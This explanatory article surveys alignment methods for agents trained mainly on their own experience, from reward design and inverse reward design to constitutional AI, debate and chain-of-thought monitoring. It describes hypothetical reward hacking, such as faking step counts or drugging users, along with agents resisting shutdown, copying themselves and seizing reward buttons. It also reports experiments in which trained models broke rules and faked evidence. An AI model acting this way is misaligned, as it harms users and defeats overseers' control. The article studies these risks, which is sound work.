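# Alignment methods for AI agents trained mainly on their own experience

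## Agents that learn from their own experience, and what alignment methods borrow from people

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. Most of the methods in common use were developed around language models, which first learn to predict human writing, take instructions in human language, and are then trained further on examples and judgements from people. An experience-trained agent instead gets most of its abilities from data it generates itself by acting in an environment and observing the results. Programs of this kind have beaten the best human players at chess and Go, and at least two companies now hope to reach general intelligence the same way. Whether an alignment method would work on such an agent depends on what the method takes from people, and at which step.

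### A warehouse robot

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. For example, a robot with wheels, a gripper and a camera might be trained to carry parcels from shelves to a loading door. Its controller is a neural network whose weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) start out random. The network has not been trained on text or on demonstrations by people. The robot trains in a simulated warehouse, where a few workers also walk the aisles, and it earns one point each time a parcel leaves through the loading door.

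The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. The reward function is the rule that scores what happens, here one point per parcel shipped and zero for everything else. At first the robot does little more than twitch. Sooner or later a parcel falls through the door by accident, and the algorithm makes the movements just before that slightly more likely. After millions of attempts, the robot has learned to drive, grip parcels and deliver them.

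One difficulty is that the points come late: a turn into the right aisle may pay off only a hundred steps afterwards. Most such agents therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. The quantity it estimates is the return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a discount factor a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, a parcel that ships a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 points today. The value V(s) of a situation s is the average return the policy gets from there onwards. The robot improves its estimates by comparing each situation with the next one:

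V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the situation that followed and α is a small step size. Suppose the robot stands in a spot it values at 0.30, moves, earns nothing, and arrives at a spot it values at 0.50. The bracket is 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.195, so with α = 0.1 the old spot's value rises to roughly 0.32. Many algorithms also use the bracket to adjust the policy. In this case the move turned out better than expected, so it becomes more likely. The computer scientist Richard Sutton described this way of learning values, called temporal-difference learning, in 1988.

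Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what they will observe and what reward they will get after a given action. With a good world model, the robot can compare the predicted results of several routes before driving, then take the best one.

People still influence this learning through the reward function engineers wrote, the simulator they built and the robot body they chose. David Silver and Richard Sutton note in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from experience is compatible with human influence, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of what it experiences.

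The alignment literature repeatedly describes two ways training can go wrong. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, the agent scores well in a way its designers did not want. For example, the robot pulls a parcel back in through the loading door and pushes it out again so that the counter registers a second shipment. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. If every simulated loading door had a green lamp above it, the robot may have learned to carry parcels to green lamps. In a real building, it would then efficiently deliver them to an emergency exit marked by a green lamp.

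A better reward function would fix the double counting but not the problem with the lamps, because "ship parcels" and "carry parcels to green lamps" earned exactly the same points in training. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. It concludes that standard testing alone cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems.

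### How a language model differs

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of human text. Along with grammar and facts, the model learns a great deal about how people behave. *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI* (Biddulph, 2026) describes a pretrained language model as already an approximate simulator of real people. People then write sample answers for the model to copy. Others compare pairs of its answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. After training, the weights stop changing, and an OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* describes such models as "literally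 frozen in deployment".

So training a language model to be honest can strengthen patterns it already has. The robot has no such patterns. It may well represent the simulated workers, because they sometimes block an aisle, but nothing else about them has ever affected its score.

Silver and Sutton observe that human data let developers skip many older reinforcement learning methods. Under RLHF, human experts' judgments replaced machine-estimated values, knowledge from text reduced the need to explore, and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for a world model. They count this as a loss, because a person who judges an action before seeing its consequences cannot reward a strategy that the person undervalues. For example, Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) recounts how the program AlphaGo won its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which Go scholars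 had dismissed for two millennia. The example also suggests that such a system may be hard to supervise, since human expertise was a poor guide to whether the move was good.

Many systems fall between the robot and the language model. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go "from nothing but the rules" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning without worked solutions from people, but it began as a model pretrained on human text. Human data may still be important when self-made data outnumbers it a thousand to one, because the human data came first and may have shaped everything after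 it.

### What a method can borrow

Alignment methods draw on people in three ways, and a method may use more than one of them.

The most fundamental thing alignment methods borrow from people is the human prior, the tendencies and concepts a model takes from pretraining on human-made data. A written rule such as "do not endanger anyone" works on a language model largely because the model already has a usable concept of danger. To give the warehouse robot the same concept, developers would have to either pretrain it on human data or arrange its experience so that it forms the concept itself. If they pretrained it on human data, it would no longer be a clear example of an agent trained on its own experience.

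A language interface is a channel through which the agent takes instructions, reasons or reports in human language. It usually comes with the human prior, but an agent can have one without the other. If engineers gave the robot a vocabulary of fifty commands and rewarded it for obeying them, it would have a narrow language interface but almost no human prior. Conversely, a network pretrained on silent video of people at work would absorb some human habits but could not take instructions or explain its actions.

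Human data, in the sense that matters here, is what developers collect from people in order to shape the agent's behaviour. It can enter at different places:

- Data can shape the policy directly. Engineers record a worker driving the robot by remote control and train the network to copy the recording.
- Data can shape the reward. A supervisor watches two clips of the robot and picks the better one, and after many such choices a second network learns to predict the supervisor's preference and supplies the score.
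- Data can go into a human model, a predictor of what a person will do. Logs of where workers walk let the robot anticipate them, or let it infer from their behaviour what they are trying to achieve.

Where human data enters the method affects how errors show up. A robot that copies a clumsy driver will be clumsy in familiar ways. A robot that optimises a flawed learned reward will search for whatever the flaw overrates, which may resemble nothing a person has ever done. A robot with a faulty model of a person may plan sensibly for preferences that the person does not have. All of this data is available to a robot that started from random weights. A supervisor can watch clips of the robot's behaviour whether or not the robot understands supervisors, so human data is in principle much easier to add afterwards than a human prior.

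### Three senses of "still applies"

The claim that an alignment method still applies to experience-trained agents can mean quite different things, and disputes about it often depend on which meaning people intend.

A method may still apply in the sense that someone can run it. Asking the warehouse robot to check its plan against a written list of principles does not apply in this sense, because the robot cannot read the list. Inspecting a method is usually enough to tell whether it can be run.

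A stricter sense is that the method still has the effect it had before. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps a language model close to a reference policy, a known policy such as an earlier version of the model. The penalty can be computed for any pair of policies, including the robot's. But the robot's earlier version drove into shelves instead of imitating people as the language model's does, so staying close to it protects nobody. This kind of failure is easy to miss because the code runs and the training curves look normal. Finding it takes an experiment, or at least a clear account of why the method worked before.

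An even stricter question is whether the method is enough for a very capable agent. A supervisor who compares clips can catch a robot that rams shelves, but may be no help with an agent whose plans run for months and rest on discoveries that no person has made. The same problem arises with language models, so a method may fall short here for reasons unrelated to where the agent's abilities came from. Nobody can yet test this directly on an experience-trained agent that capable, so answers rest on argument and extrapolation.

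### Who is building such agents

In 2025, Silver and Sutton predicted that experience would become the main source of improvement in AI and eventually dwarf the human data used in today's systems. They expected agents to learn over long streams of interaction, pursue rewards measured in the environment, and reason in their own ways. Each has since started a company based on that premise.

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised a $1.1 billion seed round in April 2026, the largest ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. The British government's Sovereign AI fund also invested. According to Stanciuc, the company had no product as of June 2026.

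Ineffable Intelligence's plan is among the purest versions of training on experience yet proposed. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its backers at the venture firm Sequoia, describe a system with "no pre-training, no human data" that learns from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". As evidence they cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) above 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for its predecessor. With a gap that size, the stronger player loses fewer than one game in a thousand. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for removing human data, since AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, and Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner.

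Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning, announced Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that the lab aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The agent would learn from each moment of experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data. Sutton's abstract for *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent with a world model. Every component of the agent learns continually, and each weight has its own adjustable step size.

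The two companies differ in a way that matters for safety. Ineffable's backers speak of a world built for teaching. Sutton and Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises as the view that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Engineers can test a robot after it finishes training in simulation, then freeze its policy. But if the robot keeps learning in a warehouse, its policy in June will differ from the one that passed the test in March, so an alignment method would have to keep working as the agent changes.

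In their joint forecast, the founders Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that moving away from human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. The second problem is hard to separate from these agents' main attraction, because overseers would struggle to follow the same non-human reasoning that investors hope for.

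Besides these drawbacks, the forecast describes several possible benefits. An agent that keeps learning could adapt to changes around it, for instance by working around broken hardware, and could change its behaviour when it notices that it is distressing people. How the agent uses these abilities depends on its reward. A robot that learns to work around a jammed conveyor could use the same skill to work around a stop button, and the workers' distress won't lower its reward unless somebody has arranged for it to. The forecast also proposes that people correct a bad reward function step by step as problems appear, with "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

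Their remaining argument is that physical experiments take time, which may slow any self-improvement that depends on them. That seems right for drug trials, but it is less reassuring for work that a computer can check, as AlphaProof's hundred million proofs suggest, or for skills that an agent can practise in a fast simulator.

This work has not yet produced a general agent on which to test alignment methods. As of December 2026, the strongest general models are still trained first on human text, however much reinforcement learning follows. Most of the direct evidence about agents without a human starting point therefore comes from games, mazes and simulated robots, which Silver and Sutton themselves describe as closed problems with precisely defined rewards. Experiments in these settings can show whether a method runs on an agent that started from random weights, and often whether it still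 serves its original purpose. They provide only weak evidence about whether the method would be enough for an agent acting in the wider world, where the rewards are disputed and the agent may be more capable than the people checking it.

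## Rewards measured in the environment and adjusted by users

Engineers wrote the warehouse robot's reward function once, before training began. A general assistant needs a more flexible reward, because one user wants to get fit and another wants to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton propose basing the agent's reward on measured results. A neural network would choose which measurements count towards each user's goal, and the user's reactions would adjust that network over time.

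### How the proposal works

The proposal starts from grounded rewards, which a program computes from the measured consequences of an action rather than from a person's judgement of it in advance. Under RLHF, an expert might read a cake recipe and score it. A grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake and said whether it was tasty. Both scores come from a person, but the eater's report measures what the recipe produced. Other grounded signals include exam results, profits, carbon dioxide levels and the tensile strength of a simulated material.

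Silver and Sutton think that optimizing a single signal of this kind well enough might produce broad intelligence, since achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. But users could not steer such an agent towards their own goals. Silver and Sutton therefore add a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number, the reward. If the user asks for help learning Spanish, the network might return the user's exam results. If the user types "improve my fitness", it might return a function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken.

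A simple version of that function is a weighted sum, with each measurement scaled to run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good):

r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × heart rate

Suppose the weights start at 0.6 for steps, 0.2 for sleep and 0.2 for heart rate. The agent finds that late-evening reminders get the user to walk more but lose some sleep. A day with reminders scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 on the three measures, for a reward of 0.72. A day without them scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.62, so the agent keeps sending reminders. After three weeks the tired user reports low satisfaction, and the weights shift to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The reward is now 0.57 for a day with reminders and 0.68 for a day without, so the agent learns to stop sending them.

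Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation, meaning that one optimisation runs inside another:

- Lower level: given weights w, find the policy π(w) with the highest expected return.
- Upper level: find the weights w for which users give the best feedback when the agent follows π(w).

The wearable tracker supplies a measurement every minute and the user supplies a rating every few weeks, so a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of learning. The chapter reports no experiment and does not specify how to train the reward network. The network would have to infer from a few ratings which of many signals made the user unhappy, which is hard because the cause may have been something else, such as a bad week at work.

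The scheme can run on an agent that started from random weights, because the agent receives only a number from the reward network. The reward network, however, has to connect the words "improve my fitness" with sleep and heart rate, and the easiest way to do this is to build it from a model pretrained on human text. Only the reward network would then contain a human prior.

Silver and Sutton claim three safety benefits for learning from experience, but only the step-by-step correction of a bad reward depends on this scheme. Their example is an AI told to maximise paperclips, which in a well-known thought experiment uses up all of Earth's resources. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the goal before that happened, much as people revise a target when somebody games it. They also concede that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks, and they list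 misuse, job losses, weaker oversight and weaker interpretability.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, replied in April 2025 with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents trained mainly on their own experience. But he expects the proposed rewards to produce agents that cooperate only while it benefits them and are indifferent to whether people live or die.

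Byrnes describes how an agent could exploit each signal. If the reward counts steps, a capable agent can take the tracker from the user and strap it to a paint shaker. If it counts sleep, the agent can drug the user. The agent could also raise most of the fitness measurements at once by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching the agent off. An agent with five years to improve a Spanish score could gather money and make copies of itself in case they prove useful, or bribe whoever runs the exam. The agent could do all of this without misunderstanding its reward. These are examples of specification gaming, and measuring real consequences does not prevent them, because a step count is still only a proxy for fitness.

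Adjusting the weights may not help either. Byrnes imagines a hundred measurements, with a learning algorithm that sets their weights according to whether the user presses a "good" or a "bad" button. He argues that if every possible weighting would lead a capable agent to do something dangerous, no method of choosing between them will help, and he calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The premise is false for a weak agent, since a fitness assistant that can only send messages will do only that under any weighting. For an agent that can tamper with the tracker, it is hard to name a safe weighting, and a penalty for tampering covers only the kinds that someone anticipated.

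The user's feedback has the same weakness. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that a system which understands people's distress and happiness signals would change course as soon as its paperclips upset them, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that such an agent can also score well by forcing or altering people into giving happier signals. The problem remains even if the agent cares only about its current weights. Suppose the fitness agent has learned to pursue steps and predicts that a complaint will lower their weight. It can prevent the complaint by letting the user rest or by blocking the complaint. Silver and Sutton count on the agent letting the user rest, but nothing in the scheme makes that the easier option.

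Developers already correct agents by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the environment, and try again. When an agent in a boat-racing game spins in circles collecting points, they can add waypoints along the course. Byrnes expects this loop to work for a good while and produce impressive and profitable agents. He expects it to fail once agents plan well enough to treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to get around. Such an agent might behave well until it has copied itself somewhere else. Clumsy early attempts would be warnings, but developers would probably train them away with the same loop and consider the problem solved.

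The way these agents learn makes some errors especially hard to correct. An agent uses its value function to compare plans, and the reward function scores a plan only after the agent has carried it out. Usually, if a plan turns out badly, its estimated value falls and the agent does not repeat it. But if the plan was to rewrite the reward function, the agent has already replaced the function that would have given the plan a low score.

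One reader objected in the comments that specification gaming makes an agent less useful as well as less safe. An agent that fakes research papers is not useful for research, so companies might have to solve the problem before building anything very powerful. The reader added that AlphaZero avoided the problem only because board games are hard to cheat at. Byrnes answered that an owner can delay the reward. For example, the owner tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after the money is in the bank and a period of checking has found no tricks. Rewards would be rare, but Byrnes thinks any agent approaching general intelligence will be able to learn from them. The method would then make money until the agent could seize the button.

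That answer is convincing for products whose owners eventually find out whether they work. Byrnes accepts that it fails for alignment research, where people can believe a wrong argument for years. His disagreement with the reader is therefore about how easily people can check such research. If checking it is much easier than producing it, owners could use agents to solve the alignment problem before those agents can seize anything.

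An agent whose reward covers only the next hour would have less reason to gather power. MONA, a Google DeepMind method, similarly restricts long-term planning. Byrnes considers this approach too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that general intelligence probably needs long-term goals.

Sutton has publicly questioned whether the danger is real, asking in a talk that Byrnes quotes whether AIs are threatening us when they "don't even exist yet". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his view that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control, and according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he prefers "decentralized cooperation" to a common purpose. Byrnes points out that Sutton's chapter predicts what future agents will do by reasoning about their algorithms, and that the same can be done for their motives. Settling who should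 control AI, which is a fair question, would not make a reward signal such as a step counter harder to fool.

Nobody has built the two-level scheme at a large enough scale to test these predictions. Developers have seen many agents exploit badly written rewards, so that part of the objection is based on observation. The claim that agents will hide their aims and resist correction is an extrapolation to agents that plan much better than any yet trained from scratch.

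### Treating the written reward as evidence

In all of Byrnes's examples, the agent takes its reward function as the definition of success. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead has the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what its designers wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the aim as inferring the true reward from a possibly misspecified one, so that the system can judge when to trust the reward it received.

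The inference relies on a simple model of designers. They write a reward with a particular training environment in mind, and they tend to choose one that leads to good behaviour there. If w is what the designers really want, w̃ is the reward they wrote and M is the training environment, then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × V(w̃; w, M))

where V is how well an agent trained on w̃ in M does by the standard of w, and β measures how reliably designers choose well. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate w.

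Suppose the warehouse engineers wrote the reward as "one point per parcel" when they could have written "one point per parcel, minus five per broken crate of glass". The robot has to work out whether they don't care about broken glass or forgot to include it.

If the simulator contained glass, the shorter reward would have produced a robot that ships ten parcels and breaks a crate, and the longer one would have produced a robot that ships nine and breaks none. Engineers who care about glass would value those results at 5 and 9, so with β = 1 they would have written the shorter reward only about 2% of the time. Engineers who are indifferent to glass would value them at 10 and 9 and would have written it 73% of the time. The shorter reward is therefore strong evidence of indifference, with a likelihood ratio of about 40 to 1.

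If the simulator contained no glass, both rewards would have produced the same robot, so the engineers' choice provides no information about glass. A robot that initially assigned equal probability to the two possibilities would still do so when it met a crate in a real building. Breaking the crate to ship one more parcel would gain 1 point and lose 2.5 on average, so the robot goes around it.

Inverse reward design requires little from people beyond a written reward and an assumption about how people write rewards. It can be used with an agent that has never seen human text, and it partly addresses Byrnes's examples. If the fitness agent could not reach the tracker during training, the written reward is not evidence that shaking the tracker counts as exercise.

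The main limitation is that the list of candidate rewards has to include everything that matters. If a robot's candidates mention only parcels and glass, its uncertainty about the reward doesn't extend to whether workers' feet matter. An agent trained from scratch also forms its own unlabelled concepts, so engineers would have to find out which of them corresponds to glass before they could write the list. Byrnes objects more generally that putting a learning algorithm inside a reward function changes the form that gaming takes without eliminating it. In this case, an agent might look for behaviour that the inference procedure wrongly rates as intended.

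### Penalising broken rules

A reward can also measure useful work accurately but omit the rules for how the work should be done. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model pretrained on text. Shen built simulated workflows whose instructions state the rules. In one, the agent completes computing jobs and is allowed a limited number of requests to an outside service. The simulation doesn't block extra requests, and making them gets more real work done. Before using a task, Shen ran reference solutions to confirm that an agent could complete it within the rules, and that breaking them could yield a higher reward than any solution that followed them.

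Some copies of the model were trained on the task reward alone. Others also lost one point for each run whose log showed a violation. Such a penalty makes following the rules the best strategy only if it is larger than the extra reward from breaking them. If the best run without a violation earns 0.7 and the best run with one earns 1.0 before the penalty, the penalty has to exceed 0.3.

On the request task, Shen compared both kinds of trained copy with the model before training. A profitable violation here is one that earned more than any honest run could.

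| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished within the rules | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done when given a larger allowance (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on an accurate reward made the model more productive but much less obedient, and the penalty removed most of the disobedience while only slightly reducing the work done. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable violation, the model trained on task reward alone committed violations in 97.9% of its runs on this task after 128 updates. Adding the penalty after a model had already learned to cheat reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

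Shen then tested whether obedience learned on one kind of task carries over to another. Two copies trained only on repairing software and publishing evidence that the repair works, where they could cheat in ways such as altering the checks or reusing an old report. One copy trained on task reward alone, and the other also received a penalty for misleading evidence. Both were then given 32 new tasks about dividing up resources within an authorised limit. The reward-only copy committed profitable violations in 45.2% of 62 runs and the penalised copy in 27.4%, a reduction of about two fifths. The penalised copy also did more work when the limit was raised, at 0.646 against 0.572. But the test compares only one trained copy of each kind, with repeated runs on the same tasks, so some of the gap may be chance.

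Transfer in the other direction was stronger on one set of tasks. Shen tested copies trained on resource limits on workflows where the rules for evidence change partway through. The penalty raised the share of runs finished within the rules from 53.1% to 89.1%. When the workflows also had permissions that the owner could revoke, the gain shrank to 10.9 percentage points.

An experience-trained agent could receive the same penalty, but the lesson might not transfer as it did for Shen's model. Exceeding an allowance and reusing an old report look similar to a model that has read a great deal about permission and honesty, and Shen's model could also read the rules of each new task. An agent without that background may treat the two as unrelated actions that lower its reward.

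### Making concern for people rewarding in itself

Shen's penalty works partly because the simulator records every violation and the agent cannot alter the record. Outside such a simulator, some violations go unseen. Byrnes observes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function cannot respond to an undetected lie.

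Byrnes's companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the literature fits this description, including the two-level scheme and Shen's penalty. Under such a reward, an agent keeps whatever it gains by breaking a rule unnoticed, so training reinforces undetected rule-breaking. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), also by Byrnes and about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that any method that searches hard for ways to maximise an objective tends to exploit such loopholes. For example, an agent whose objective is the human's happiness would have a reason to drug the human.

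Byrnes's main counterexample is people. He says the human brain also learns by reinforcement, with a built-in reward function that makes pain bad and food good, yet most people are not ruthless. He thinks this is because some human rewards respond to thoughts. For example, someone who believes that a distant friend is suffering feels bad immediately, whether or not anyone is watching.

Byrnes offers a hypothesis about how the brain does this. Inborn circuits respond to faces, voices and human touch. A second, learned circuit picks up which patterns of thought go with a person being present. It learns only while the inborn circuits detect someone, but it keeps responding at other times. The thought of an absent person can therefore still trigger sympathy, and the brain does not learn that it can harm absent people without feeling bad. Byrnes uses fear of spiders to show why this matters. If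 only the sight of a spider felt bad, people would learn to close their eyes.

For the warehouse robot, engineers might add a sensor that reliably detects when a worker has been hurt. They would train a small network to recognise the activity inside the robot's world model at those moments, and the network would learn only while a worker is in view. If the robot later considered a shortcut around a blind corner and its world model predicted a collision, the network would respond and the reward would drop before the robot moved. The robot would therefore gain nothing from being unobserved. This method needs no human text, instructions or demonstrations, which makes it one of the few alignment ideas designed for agents of this kind from the start.

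Byrnes also describes an approval reward, the small pleasure people get from imagining how others would see them. It makes following a norm feel good at the time, so people come to care about how they act as well as about the results. Byrnes thinks desires about how to act are safer because they do not directly encourage long-term scheming.

Most of the design is missing. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the social part of the brain's reward function works, and that his own account needs testing against experiments and detailed maps of the brain's wiring. Researchers have also paid little attention to what the reward should be. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on that question and the rest on how to maximise the reward.

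Adjusting an agent's desires to fit its reward function also poses a technical dilemma. If the adjustment never stops, the desires come to fit the function's loopholes too. If it stops early, the desires depend on the order in which the agent learned things, and may generalise poorly to new situations. The robot would face both problems. As its world model goes on learning, the small network may no longer recognise what it was trained to recognise. The robot could also learn to plan without representing workers at all.

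Humans are only a partly encouraging example. Byrnes cites the Europeans who killed and enslaved Native Americans to show how a stronger group may treat a weaker one, and those Europeans presumably had the usual social drives. He still thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, since some very capable people are also kind, but he says that nobody, himself included, has a plan for writing one.

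## Written principles, readable reasoning and debate

Developers of language models mostly state what they want in ordinary sentences and have a model apply them, instead of writing concern for people into a reward function. This only works if something in the training process can already read the sentences and relate them to what they describe. Usually that is the model being trained, so developers cannot use these methods as they stand on an agent with neither a human prior nor a language interface.

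### Constitutional training

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. It replaces human judgements of harmful answers with a short list of written principles. The original procedure has five steps:

1. A language model that people have already trained to be helpful gets a harmful request, such as how to pick a neighbour's lock, and drafts an answer.
2. The model reads its draft next to one of the principles and writes a critique of where the draft falls short.
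3. The model revises the draft to fix those faults. Developers then train a model to give the revised answers directly.
4. The newly trained model writes two answers to each request, and a language model picks the one that fits a principle better. A reward model learns to predict these choices.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the model to score well on the reward model.

Critique, revision and comparison all require a model that understands the principle. The warehouse robot could drive a route as the equivalent of a draft, and it could train on a reward model's score. But it could not check its route against a principle and work out which corner it took too fast. Another system could do the comparing, because the judge does not have to be the model in training.

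The reinforcement learning step also depends on pretraining, though less visibly. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes constitutional AI and similar methods as favouring some of the behaviour patterns a model learned in pretraining over others. He illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model gives a correct proof of a difficult result: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. With those numbers, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten by which the probability rises. If considerate behaviour works the same way, a few pages of principles can change a language model a great deal, whereas the robot would have to slow down for workers by chance before any reward could reinforce it.

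When a single reward model combines all the principles, developers cannot easily tell which one caused a low score. *QA-LIGN* (2025) keeps the principles separate by giving the judge different questions for each. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns a constitution into a rubric with an adjustable weight for each item. In its experiments on political alignment and on the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, changing one weight predictably changed the targeted behaviour and had little effect on other behaviour. Both methods are for language models, but a judge could also score a robot's behaviour item by item.

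### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues described in 2024, trains a model to reason about written rules while it answers. The model first answers requests with the safety policy in its prompt and writes out how the policy applies. A second model, which is also given the policy, grades the results. Developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the good examples, so that it learns to recall the rules. They finish with reinforcement learning.

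How well this works depends heavily on the model reading the principles. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three sizes of the language model Qwen3 write safety guidelines from a few examples, then apply each other's. When the middle-sized model used its own guideline, its rate of safe responses to one set of disguised harmful requests rose from 6.7% to 93.3%, and it refused no more harmless requests than before. On the same set, the smallest model averaged 0.778 for applying a guideline and the largest averaged 0.900. The wording also mattered, since on another set the smallest model's score rose from 0.776 to 0.928 when it used the middle-sized model's guideline instead of its own.

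Engineers would have to translate the policy into measurable rules for the robot, such as a speed limit within two metres of a person. The robot could obey that rule, but it could not apply the policy to a hazard the engineers had not thought of, such as a ladder with someone on it.

### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. Each copy therefore has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so a judge could supervise debaters who know more than the judge does. Debaters usually argue in language, stating claims, breaking them into smaller ones and attacking the weakest.

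Irving and his colleagues' experiment used no language. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and each move revealed one pixel to a judge that saw only the revealed pixels. The judge identified more digits correctly than when it saw the same number of pixels chosen at random. So debate needs a way to show evidence, but that doesn't have to be language. Two networks could show a judge frames from the robot's camera log, one to prove that a route was safe and the other to point out a near miss. That could settle what the robot did, but not why it did it or what it would do next. The debaters would also need separate training in picking frames, since carrying parcels doesn't teach that skill.

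### Reading a model's reasoning

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. A person or another model can monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour before the model acts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for this to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, and that reasoning must be readable and match what the model actually computed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and must catch more of it than a monitor that sees only actions.

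An agent without language does not meet the first condition, though its overseers can still watch its actions or try to read its internal activity. An agent with language can gradually lose readable reasoning, because reinforcement learning usually scores only the final result.

In 2025, models' written reasoning was still easy to read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade the reasoning of five models from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow it, and separately on whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. On difficult problems the models had solved, average scores were 97–99.9% of the maximum for readability and 95–99% for completeness. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. The test did not check whether the reasoning reflected the computation behind the answer, and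 no model was trying to hide anything.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested more directly whether the reasoning matters to the answer. They cut a model's reasoning short at each point, forced it to answer, and compared its confidence with its confidence after the full text:

importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

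Here T is the length of the reasoning in tokens (words or pieces of words), pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the final answer has a probability of 90% before the model starts reasoning and stays at 90% throughout, the score is zero. A second score measures whether another model gives the same answer when given only the reasoning as when given both the reasoning and the question.

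Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The importance of the reasoning fell on 19 kinds and its sufficiency on 17. Where both ended up low, a copy trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Importance rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. This fits the 2025 results, which came from problems hard enough to require written reasoning.

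Two remedies worked: training the model on a small set of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, and rewarding importance and sufficiency directly, which did not reduce accuracy. Both need a model that can already write and read explanations. Reasoning that started out clear tended to stay clear, but an agent trained from scratch has no clear reasoning to preserve.

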